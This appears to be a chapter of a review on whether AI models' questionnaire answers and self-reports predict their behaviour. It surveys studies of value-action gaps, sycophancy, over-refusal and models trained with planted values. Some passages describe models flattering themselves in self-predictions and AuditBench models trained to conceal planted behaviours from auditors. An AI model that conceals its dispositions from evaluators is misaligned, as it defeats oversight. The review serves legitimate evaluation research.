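The criterion needs enough manuscripts to be reliable. Suppose that models name the main fault in 60 per cent of cases on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 manuscripts per model, sampling error adds more variance than the real differences between models, and the criterion's reliability is only about 0.47. With 100 manuscripts, it is about 0.81. An unreliable criterion limits how strongly the probe can correlate with it, so a weak correlation with 20 manuscripts could be due to the criterion rather than the probe.

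The model should take the probe and write its feedback in separate conversations, because real users' conversations won't contain its answers to the probe.

Evaluators also have to decide what to correlate. A correlation across models tests whether the models that claim the most honesty give the most honest feedback, which is what a company choosing between models wants to know. A correlation across settings tests whether one model acts more honestly under the system prompts where it claims more honesty. A correlation across values tests whether the values a model rates highest most often decide its choices. These correlations can differ greatly. If every model puts honesty above tradition in both words and actions, the correlation across values may be high even though small differences in how much honesty each model claims don't predict how honestly it acts.

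### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

Juan Manuel Contreras correlated models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Most earlier studies had used questionnaires designed for people, so their failure to predict behaviour well might only mean that human traits describe models poorly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered every item 30 times.

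Factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five factors, measured by 100 of the statements. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgement. Guardedness means refusing ambiguous requests, and boldness means offering original and confident opinions. Verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the two halves of the runs produced nearly identical factors.

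To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models an opportunity to show these tendencies without requiring them to. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three model judges rated the full set, but each skipped replies from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models and the reliability of the human ratings.

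| Factor | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | –0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | –0.14 | –0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | –0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

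The models' self-descriptions correlated only weakly with people's ratings, at 0.09 on average (95 per cent confidence interval –0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so unreliability can't explain the low figure. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People and judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions matched neither group's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

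Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction for unreliability, but the interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from –0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably more words (correlation 0.12). They may have been describing a habit of adding unrequested material, which people notice even in a short reply.

Contreras also tried to measure behaviour without raters, by counting words and phrases. This avoids disagreement between raters but can introduce other errors. People tended to rate models that used more refusal phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of –0.42, so Contreras did not interpret the refusal-phrase count. An evaluator who hadn't compared the count with human ratings might have used it as a measure of caution.

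On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The correlation with the judges remained after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The models and judges may have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras tested it without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication. But it is a good reason to check model judges against people before using them to validate a model's self-description.

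The study provides strong evidence against a moderate average link, but weaker evidence about each factor. For example, the interval for boldness runs from –0.33 to 0.47, and correcting for unreliability would raise the upper end to about 0.69. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The 20 requests may also have given models too few chances to show some tendencies. Even so, an evaluator could not have told from an alpha of 0.93 that four of the five scores predicted almost nothing.

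### Asking about a specific behaviour

A questionnaire might predict a behaviour better if it asked about that exact behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using the theory of planned behaviour. In this psychological theory, a person's attitude, the expectations of others and a sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the behaviour. Its questions specify a target, action, context and time. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, whereas correlations for broad personality traits rarely exceed 0.20.

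The researchers asked 11 models about four behaviours, then tested each behaviour. A card game measured risk-taking, and a task with social pressure measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others. They tested honesty by examining how the models reported their confidence in their answers, and implicit bias through word associations. Each model completed the tasks under 54 conditions, which differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questions.

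When the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour on the first three tasks was 0.40. The best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks. Specific questions therefore predicted behaviour much better than Big Five traits did, at least when they were in the same conversation as the task.

Separating the conversations greatly changed the results for one task. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the shared conversation and in the separate one.

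| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | –0.07 | –0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | –0.59 | –0.66 | 0.98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation for implicit bias as consistent with their theory. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, and models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in a given condition also produced more stereotyped associations in that condition. But a theory compatible with a strong positive correlation on some tasks and a strong negative one on another is hard to refute. To use the score, an evaluator would also have to know in advance whether the correlation is positive or negative.

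### Priming or a common cause

A correlation between stated values and behaviour within one conversation can come from priming. Suppose a questionnaire asks a model whether it will stand by its judgement under pressure, and the model says it will. If that answer is still in the conversation when a user insists on a false opinion, the model may resist in order to stay consistent with it, in which case the questionnaire has changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

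A common cause would make a model's stated values and behaviour agree even if the model answered the questions in one conversation and did the task in another. For example, training might make a model more likely both to endorse careful statements of confidence and to make them.

The results for sycophancy point to priming. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the models' answers about sycophancy stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two arrangements, but their behaviour changed. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between the two sets of behaviour was –0.96, so the conditions that produced the most sycophancy in one arrangement tended to produce the least in the other.

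The evidence for honesty was stronger and is consistent with a common cause, but that cause may not lie in the weights. Both conversations used the same system prompt, which might make a model more careful in each. Kocielnik and colleagues also call this evidence provisional because the design of their honesty questions prevented one of their checks. The task concerns reported confidence, so it doesn't directly test whether a model would tell a writer something painful.

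The averages hide large differences between models. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation after the separation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation for honesty was –0.73 even within one conversation. An evaluator who finds that honest answers predict honest behaviour in one model cannot assume the same of another.

Giving the models 30 varied personas made their self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next, but did little to make those reports better predictors of behaviour. Across conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty and rose only from –0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy. A company that gives its assistant a frank persona may therefore get a model that reliably describes itself as frank but gives no franker feedback.

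The correlations for people (0.47) and models (0.40) are also less comparable than they look, because the first describes differences between people and the second describes changes within each model across conditions. The study gives good reason to ask specific questions, such as "When an author asks for feedback on an unpublished novel, I intend to name its most serious fault." It doesn't show that the model that scores highest on that question will give the most honest feedback.

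### Questionnaires and the probability of replies

Researchers studying values have mostly compared priorities within each model. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two value profiles for each of eight open models, one based on the model's questionnaire answers and the other on how likely it was to produce Value Portrait's replies. The second profile scored each value by the average log-probability of the replies linked to it.

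The PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21 ranked a model's ten values in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The probability-based ranking correlated only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. Its correlation with the PVQ-40 varied from –0.08 for Qwen 3 30B to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B, so the questionnaire predicted the probability-based ranking reasonably well for some models but was useless for others.

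Song and colleagues then examined whether items for the same value received similar scores. On the PVQ-40, the value an item belonged to accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. For the probabilities of replies, it accounted for about 4 per cent, as expected by chance.

They attribute this to the questionnaire's obvious wording, which lets models recognise the value being measured and answer accordingly. They asked models whether an item measured a given value and scored the answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. The average score was 0.68 for the PVQ-40 and only 0.10 for Value Portrait.

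The same pattern appeared when models adopted personas such as an elderly or right-wing person. Their PVQ-40 scores moved in the same direction as the real group's values in 62 of 80 comparisons, but the probabilities did so in only 40 of 80, the rate expected by chance. The models appear to have learned stereotypes that help them complete a questionnaire but don't consistently affect these replies.

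The probability scores also have weaknesses, so the low agreement does not prove that the questionnaires are wrong. Value Portrait's links between replies and values are often weak, so models may fail to recognise a value in a reply that hardly expresses it. The researchers' formula also does not correct for length. Longer replies are usually less probable, so a value could rank low simply because its replies are long.

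The models did not write these replies either. To check that the replies were plausible, the researchers had each model generate ten of its own to every message, then ranked these with Value Portrait's five by probability. The most probable Value Portrait reply typically came fourth out of 15. The replies are therefore reasonable candidates, but the probabilities a model assigns to fixed texts are still only an indirect measure of what it tells its users.

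### Declared and enacted values

Huang and colleagues gave ten models the PVQ-40 and also tested how the models chose between courses of action. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write actions to express each of Schwartz's ten values. They arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. They also gave the questionnaire and a sample of the questions to 47 people.

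The values people and models declared on the PVQ-40 questionnaire correlated only modestly with the values they acted on in their choices, at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Misunderstanding the options can't explain much of the gap between the models' declared values and their choices, because four of the models picked the right action 88.7 per cent of the time when researchers named a value and asked which action matched it.

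The difference between 0.41 and 0.32 is too small to show that people are more consistent than models, because both figures compare average results over only ten values. If we treat the values as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the models runs from about –0.39 to 0.79. Averages also don't show whether the people who care most about tradition choose traditional actions most often, which is what a psychologist would most want to know.

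The share of choices that went to each value was almost the same across models, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models. Even a perfect questionnaire could not have predicted differences between models on this measure, because there were hardly any.

The models' average choices also correlated 0.99 with those of the human group, possibly because some actions were better advice. In one example, a separated father wants to take his son to his new partner's house, and the mother is upset that he didn't consult her. She could use her position as a parent to demand a say in future plans, or meet with him to clarify their agreement. A respondent might prefer the meeting because it is more likely to work, not because of the value the researchers matched to it.

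In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) made the comparison more specific by testing 56 narrower values from Schwartz's theory in settings that combined one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. Seven models first stated whether they agreed with a value in each setting. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For social power in health, the action that expressed the value was to choose the family's doctor and make sure that everyone complied.

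Shen and colleagues measured agreement between statements and actions with the F1 score, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions matched in 84.5 per cent of 7,392 cases and conflicted in the other 1,144. F1 is much lower because the researchers coded disagreement with a value as the positive result, and F1 ignores cases where both results are negative, which here means the model endorsed the value and acted on it. A model that did this every time would be perfectly consistent, yet its F1 would be zero or undefined. Simple agreement can make the gap look too small, because if a model favours the value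 nearly every time in both tasks, its answers will often match by chance. Evaluators should report the full table of matches and mismatches.

### Letters, housing advice and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas.

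Models' scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the scores' correlations with behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to appear more prejudiced in their letters and recommendations.

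The measure of sexism in the letters has a flaw that could affect this result. Jung and colleagues counted words from lists that earlier research associates with gender stereotypes, such as "warm" and "caring" for women. The list of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". In English, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so letters about women contain more of the listed words for grammatical reasons. The models' scores were also close together, from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping, so small differences in how often the models used pronouns could have changed their order.

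The housing measure is more convincing. For each of ten American cities, the researchers gave every model the same list of neighbourhoods for a Black user and a white user, then compared the income, rent, employment and other conditions of the places it recommended. Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest gap in favour of white users, 3.21 points on the researchers' index, while Gemma 3 1B had a gap of 0.01.

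Capability may partly explain why the correlation is negative. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but showed larger racial gaps in their recommendations. Larger models may be better at recognising the acceptable answer and at using every detail in a request, including the user's race. A small model that picks neighbourhoods almost at random would treat both users equally without being fair in any useful sense. Gemma 3 1B also changed all of its answers to the racism questionnaire when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so its score on the questionnaire means little.

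Even so, the questionnaires do not reliably predict behaviour. A company that chose the model with the lowest racism score could still have ended up with one that steered Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods.

### Where neutral answers are allowed

A ranking of values can depend on whether the model is allowed to decline to choose. LitmusValues, a framework by Chiu and colleagues, measures 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, taken from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. According to *Mind the Gap*, they started from 1,040 short questions about risky behaviour by AI, such as whether to lie to save a sick child. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand each question into ten detailed dilemmas, each with two possible actions.

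Evaluators can rank a model's revealed values by applying Elo ratings, a method from chess closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, to its choices in the dilemmas. They can compare this with its stated ranking, which comes from abstract questions about which of two values matters more. Either ranking is useful as a warning of risky behaviour only if it predicts what the model does in a separate test, because predicting its answers to more dilemmas of the same kind shows only that it answers dilemmas consistently.

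In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings for 24 models while changing which answers the models could give. When the models had to choose every time, the correlation between the rankings varied widely. Allowing "equal preference" and "depends" in the abstract questions, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, raised the correlation for many models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Also allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas lowered it to near zero or below for many models.

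The rise makes sense if forced answers contain noise. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose, its ranking of those two will be arbitrary and unrelated to its choices in the dilemmas. Dropping the neutral answers removes that part of the ranking.

But dropping too many neutral answers leaves too few choices to rank the values. Models gave neutral answers to 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract questions. If a model answers 95 per cent of the 240 questions neutrally, only 12 choices remain, and connecting 16 values in a single ranking takes at least 15. The remaining choices may also come from unusually easy comparisons. Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, so the correlations near zero reflect a shortage of choices as much as a conflict between stated values and behaviour.

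Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. If the gap arose only because the dilemmas didn't mention the model's priorities, adding the ranking should have closed it. The correlation improved for a few models but fell for many others, including the Claude models. However, a list of 16 values is a crude instruction, and a model may be unable to work out what it implies for a particular dilemma.

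"Depends" is often a sensible answer to an abstract question, such as whether truth matters more than privacy, because the answer varies with the case. In the dilemmas, the evaluator should allow the responses that the model could give in the service where people will use it, and report how often the model chose each one. For example, a model that reviews manuscripts has to write something, so it cannot refuse to choose, although it can ask whether the author wants frank criticism.

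### The dispute over the gap

*Mind the Gap* supports the objection that the gap between stated and revealed values comes from the method used to measure it. If one change in the answer options can move a correlation from 0.2 to 0.7, no single number describes the gap, but this doesn't show that stated values predict behaviour. Contreras compared models using a fixed method, and the models' self-descriptions still mostly failed to match people's ratings. Evaluators should choose the protocol that best matches the intended use before they see any results, because otherwise they can pick the one that gives the correlation they prefer.

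Another objection is that a model's choice in a dilemma is just more text. This objection is valid for the studies by Huang, Shen and Mahajan and their colleagues, in which "acting" meant selecting a described action. Those studies compare two kinds of answers, and a mismatch between them doesn't establish how the model behaves with users. But a chatbot's text can also be its behaviour. A reference letter it writes affects the applicant, and its feedback on a novel affects the author. If a model can send emails or change files, the evaluator has to observe what it does with those tools. In either case, a model that recognises the task as a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

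Psychologists would add that broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, because many other things affect each act. A fairer test averages over many acts. If a trait correlates 0.2 with one act, and the acts correlate 0.1 with one another, the correlation with an average of k acts is:

correlation with the average = 0.2 × √k / √(1 + 0.1 × (k – 1))

For 20 acts this gives about 0.53. A study that compares a general honesty score with a single reply could therefore miss a useful relation. This objection helps explain why the Big Five did so badly in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues. It applies less to Contreras's study, whose items described chatbots' own habits and whose ratings covered replies to 20 different requests.

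The last defence of stated values is that people don't always live up to theirs either. In Huang and colleagues' study, people's declared and enacted values correlated at only 0.41, yet psychologists still find questionnaires useful. One reason is that a psychologist can't easily observe the same person in 100 situations that test their honesty, so a questionnaire with a modest correlation may be the best measure available.

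Evaluators can observe a model with much less effort. In the earlier example, where models' true rates of naming the main fault had a standard deviation of 10 points, a model's result on five manuscripts would correlate about 0.42 with its true rate. Twenty manuscripts would raise this to 0.68. The company would learn more from an afternoon of test submissions than from a questionnaire, unless it predicted feedback far better than the questionnaires in these studies predicted behaviour. Questionnaires would be more valuable for behaviour that is too rare or dangerous to sample, such as sabotage, but evaluators have the least data for checking those predictions.

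## Testing the probe on models with known values

Sabotage almost never occurs, so an evaluator can't check a questionnaire about it against ordinary behaviour, but can train a model to be prone to sabotage and see whether the questionnaire detects it. Psychologists can compare people whose values probably differ, such as nuns and stockbrokers, but they can rarely give a random half of their volunteers new values. AI researchers use the term "model organism" for a model trained to have a known property, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

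### Planting a value

To test the honesty probe, the evaluator trains several copies of one model on different text. Some copies learn from feedback that names a manuscript's main fault, and others from feedback that omits it. The evaluator trains the remaining copies on neutral text, such as cooking instructions, because any further training can shift a model's answers to a questionnaire.

The honest and flattering feedback should match in length and tone, or the copies may learn bluntness instead of honesty. Neither set should contain the probe's statements or general remarks about honesty, because a copy could then learn the right answers without the behaviour. The examples should cover all six kinds of situation in the probe. A copy trained only on feedback about manuscripts may learn a habit limited to manuscripts, and a low score on statements about gifts would then be correct.

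The evaluator repeats each kind of training at several strengths, since a good probe should detect a value's strength as well as its direction. A colleague then replaces the models' names with codes, so that whoever scores the answers doesn't know how each copy was trained. Researchers already use blinding in auditing games, where teams search a model for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (2026), a paper about a collection of models with hidden behaviours, describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found the planted objective.

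The table gives illustrative results for two possible probes.

| Training | Weak manuscripts whose main fault the model names | Score on a probe that works | Score on a probe that detects only approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against honesty | 20% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Mildly against honesty | 40% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Neutral | 55% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Mildly towards honesty | 75% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Strongly towards honesty | 90% | 5.2 | 4.9 |

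Both probes could have excellent test-retest reliability. Only the first tracks the change that the evaluator made.

### Checking that the value took hold

The table's second column is essential because training often fails to produce the intended value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to induce 15 values, including honesty, empathy and privacy, in eight open models. They took existing pairs of chatbot replies and had a language model label the values in each reply. For every value, they kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed it and trained the models to prefer that reply. They also tried asking for the value in a system prompt, both with and without the training. The models then answered 6,360 prompts about political issues, and the researchers measured how often the replies expressed the intended value.

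| Model | No induction | Training | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (base) | 1.4% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8% | 4.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

Training alone barely changed the models that already followed instructions. An evaluator who trained such a model towards honesty in this way and found no change in its probe score might blame the probe when the training had failed.

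Arora and colleagues varied a setting that controls how far training can move a model from its starting point. With training and prompt combined, the share of replies expressing honesty rose from 16 per cent at the weakest of four training levels to 59 per cent at the strongest.

These percentages depend on a language model that both selected the training examples and labelled the final replies. If it mistook a frank tone for honesty, a model trained on its examples would learn to sound frank and be scored as honest. Human annotators confirmed its labels for 84 per cent of the honesty examples they checked, but for only 38 per cent of the empathy examples. Behaviour checks should therefore use a different judge from the one that chose the training data.

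Training for one value also changed others. Models trained to be honest often expressed respect and transparency too, and training for any of the 15 values made models more validating towards users. This matters for the honesty probe because a model that learns honesty and validation together may not put honesty first when the two conflict. The evaluator should therefore also measure kindness in every copy.

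Even published model organisms can fail a behaviour check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench against preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to relevant prompts. It also had to do so more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Failure to detect the planted behaviour in the other six would be weak evidence against a probe.

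*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model with planted values must keep its general abilities. A copy that can no longer follow a plot will miss faults in manuscripts regardless of its values.

### Dispositions that models describe without being told

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe a disposition they learned only from examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, they trained models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability*, the examples showed the behaviour without describing it, and the later questions did not hint at it. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models called themselves risk-seeking.

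Two other experiments used models trained to write insecure code and models trained to play a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. After full fine-tuning, the models' self-descriptions matched their training in 100 per cent of answers about risk, 82 per cent of those about code and 68 to 72 per cent of those about the secret word.

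The researchers then replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it runs. One vector for each behaviour produced almost the same self-descriptions, with matches of 100 per cent for risk, 87 per cent for code and 61 to 66 per cent for the secret word. The effect was also specific, as the vectors for risk produced matching answers to only 18 to 22 per cent of the questions about code.

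Researchers disagree about what this implies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the success of a steering vector as a sign that models partly detect their own dispositions by introspection. But a vector that pushes a model towards the idea of risk could change its choices and its self-description separately, without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, that training a model to make risky choices also happens to teach it the matching self-description.

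Under either explanation, the self-report would be informative about these models, because the same training changed both their answers and their choices. The second explanation gives less reason to expect accurate reports from other models, since other kinds of training may not have the same side effect.

### Reporting trained preference weights

Plunkett and colleagues asked for more than a one-word description. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between –100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the option with the higher total:

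total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on it, rescaled so that square metres and ceiling heights are comparable. The models received 50 choices per character but not the weights.

After training, each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers used logistic regression to infer the weight each attribute carried in those choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

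| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred weights and reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | –0.01 |
| Inferred weights and reports after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row confirms that the training worked. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get the answers right by knowing what most people like in a condo, and the low correlations for the untrained models support this. The reports and choices came from separate conversations, so the models couldn't have inferred their preferences from their earlier choices, and a report couldn't have primed a choice.

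For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about 100 new characters with no planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. That result is harder to interpret, because the models' general ideas about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

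A correlation of 0.54 is impressive for an ability that nobody trained, though it leaves about 71 per cent of the variance in the weights unexplained. Unlike the honesty probe, the task gave the models no approved answer to give instead of an accurate one, because no answer about Macbeth's preferences in ceilings sounds better than another. The study therefore can't show that a model would report a preference that sounds bad, such as one for flattering people.

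Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly notes that the reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. Stored knowledge would be enough for an evaluator as long as it stayed accurate, but later training could change a model's choices without updating that knowledge.

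### Same choices, different reports

Plunkett later helped test the method on open models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on 100 characters. All sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended and inferred weights. But only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports correlated negatively with choices.

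Accurate reports also appeared much later in training than accurate choices. The researchers saved two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model during a lighter training run.

| Saved version | Intended weights and choices | Choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A self-report probe would work well on the later version but be nearly useless on the earlier one, even though the two make similar choices. An evaluator who tested only the later version would miss this. Planted models should therefore include several stages of training as well as several strengths.

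The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if training stores it in a layer early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. They tested this with the 14-billion-parameter model, which couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. The accuracy of a model's reports can therefore depend on which layers were trained, a detail unrelated to how strongly the model holds the preference.

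Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found a clearer failure. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter, when writing recipes. Two training methods raised the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent. But when asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five after one method and 0.07 after the other, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples in which the model described its own rule did not help.

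This failure may be partly due to the model learning to avoid the words themselves, since a model that has learned not to write "garlic" will struggle to report that it avoids garlic. When the model described what a professional chef would use, the share of dishes for which it correctly named at least one banned ingredient fell from 93 per cent before training to 36 per cent with one training method and 14 per cent with the other. Planting honesty in a model could cause a similar problem if the training penalised certain words of praise, because the probe might then detect the missing words instead of the value.

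### Why a planted value may be easier to report

Self-reports look much worse when nobody has planted a value in the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked nine models from six companies to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers correlated each model's predictions with its actual rates across conditions such as these subjects.

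| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
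| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions of its behaviour than asking it about AI in general, but it did make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

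Predicting a rate of sycophancy is a different task from reporting a weight, so the contrast with Plunkett and colleagues isn't a clean comparison of planted and ordinary values. But there are good reasons to expect planted values to be easier to report. Fine-tuning on one behaviour makes a small, concentrated change to a model. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), this can leave a simple trace in the activations that helps the model describe the behaviour, and the effect weakens when the behaviour depends on a trigger. Ordinary training combines many values, and their effects vary with context.

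The training material can also make a planted property easier to detect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training models on invented documents. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was an effective way to find the implanted fact, partly because the documents had treated it as surprising. Training material doesn't mark an ordinary value in this way.

Ordinary training may also use one set of examples that teaches a model to praise honesty and another that teaches it to flatter users. A test on planted models misses this problem if the same new examples shape both the models' answers and their behaviour. To test for it, an evaluator could first train every copy to endorse honesty in general terms and then train half of them to flatter writers. If both groups still get the same high score on a questionnaire, the questionnaire can't detect the conflict that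 matters most to the manuscript service.

Self-reports are useful for suggesting what to test, and an accurate report from a model with a planted value shows that accurate self-reports are possible. But an honesty probe that detects planted honesty may still miss honesty that comes from ordinary training. Failure is more informative, because a probe that misses a strong, confirmed value under these favourable conditions is unlikely to find a weaker one in a commercial model.

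Some planted values are harder to find because researchers train the model to conceal them. AuditBench, for example, includes models trained not to disclose their planted values when asked directly. An evaluator who is worried about deception should also test the probe on such models and report those results separately.

### Values from a prompt

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) induced Schwartz's ten values in seven open models without training them. They told each model to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and added a sentence describing that value. Each model then completed the PVQ-40 and five measures of behaviour, covering donations, helping, everyday actions, personality and a game about sharing money. The researchers repeated every prompt 100 times.

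They then compared the relations between values and behaviour in the models with those earlier studies had found in people. If people who value benevolence tend to help more and people who value power tend to help less, the same should be true of a model's answers. The average correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.46 for Llama 3 8B to 0.68 for Qwen3 235B. Across models, the correlation was highest for the money game (0.78) and lowest for the questionnaire on helping (0.39).

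Most of these measures of behaviour are themselves questionnaires, so a model that says it would often help others is describing itself a second time. Even the money game involves no real money. The study is good evidence that models know which actions go with which values, and Yehudai and colleagues recommend the method for simulating people. The study doesn't test whether a value changes what a model does for a user.

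A value set by a prompt is also too easy for the probe to detect. The description of power mentions status, prestige and control over people and resources, which are also the subjects of the power portraits in the PVQ-40. The model can work out its answers from the description as it completes the questionnaire. A model that has learned a value through training has no such description in its prompt, so the value has to affect its answers through its weights.

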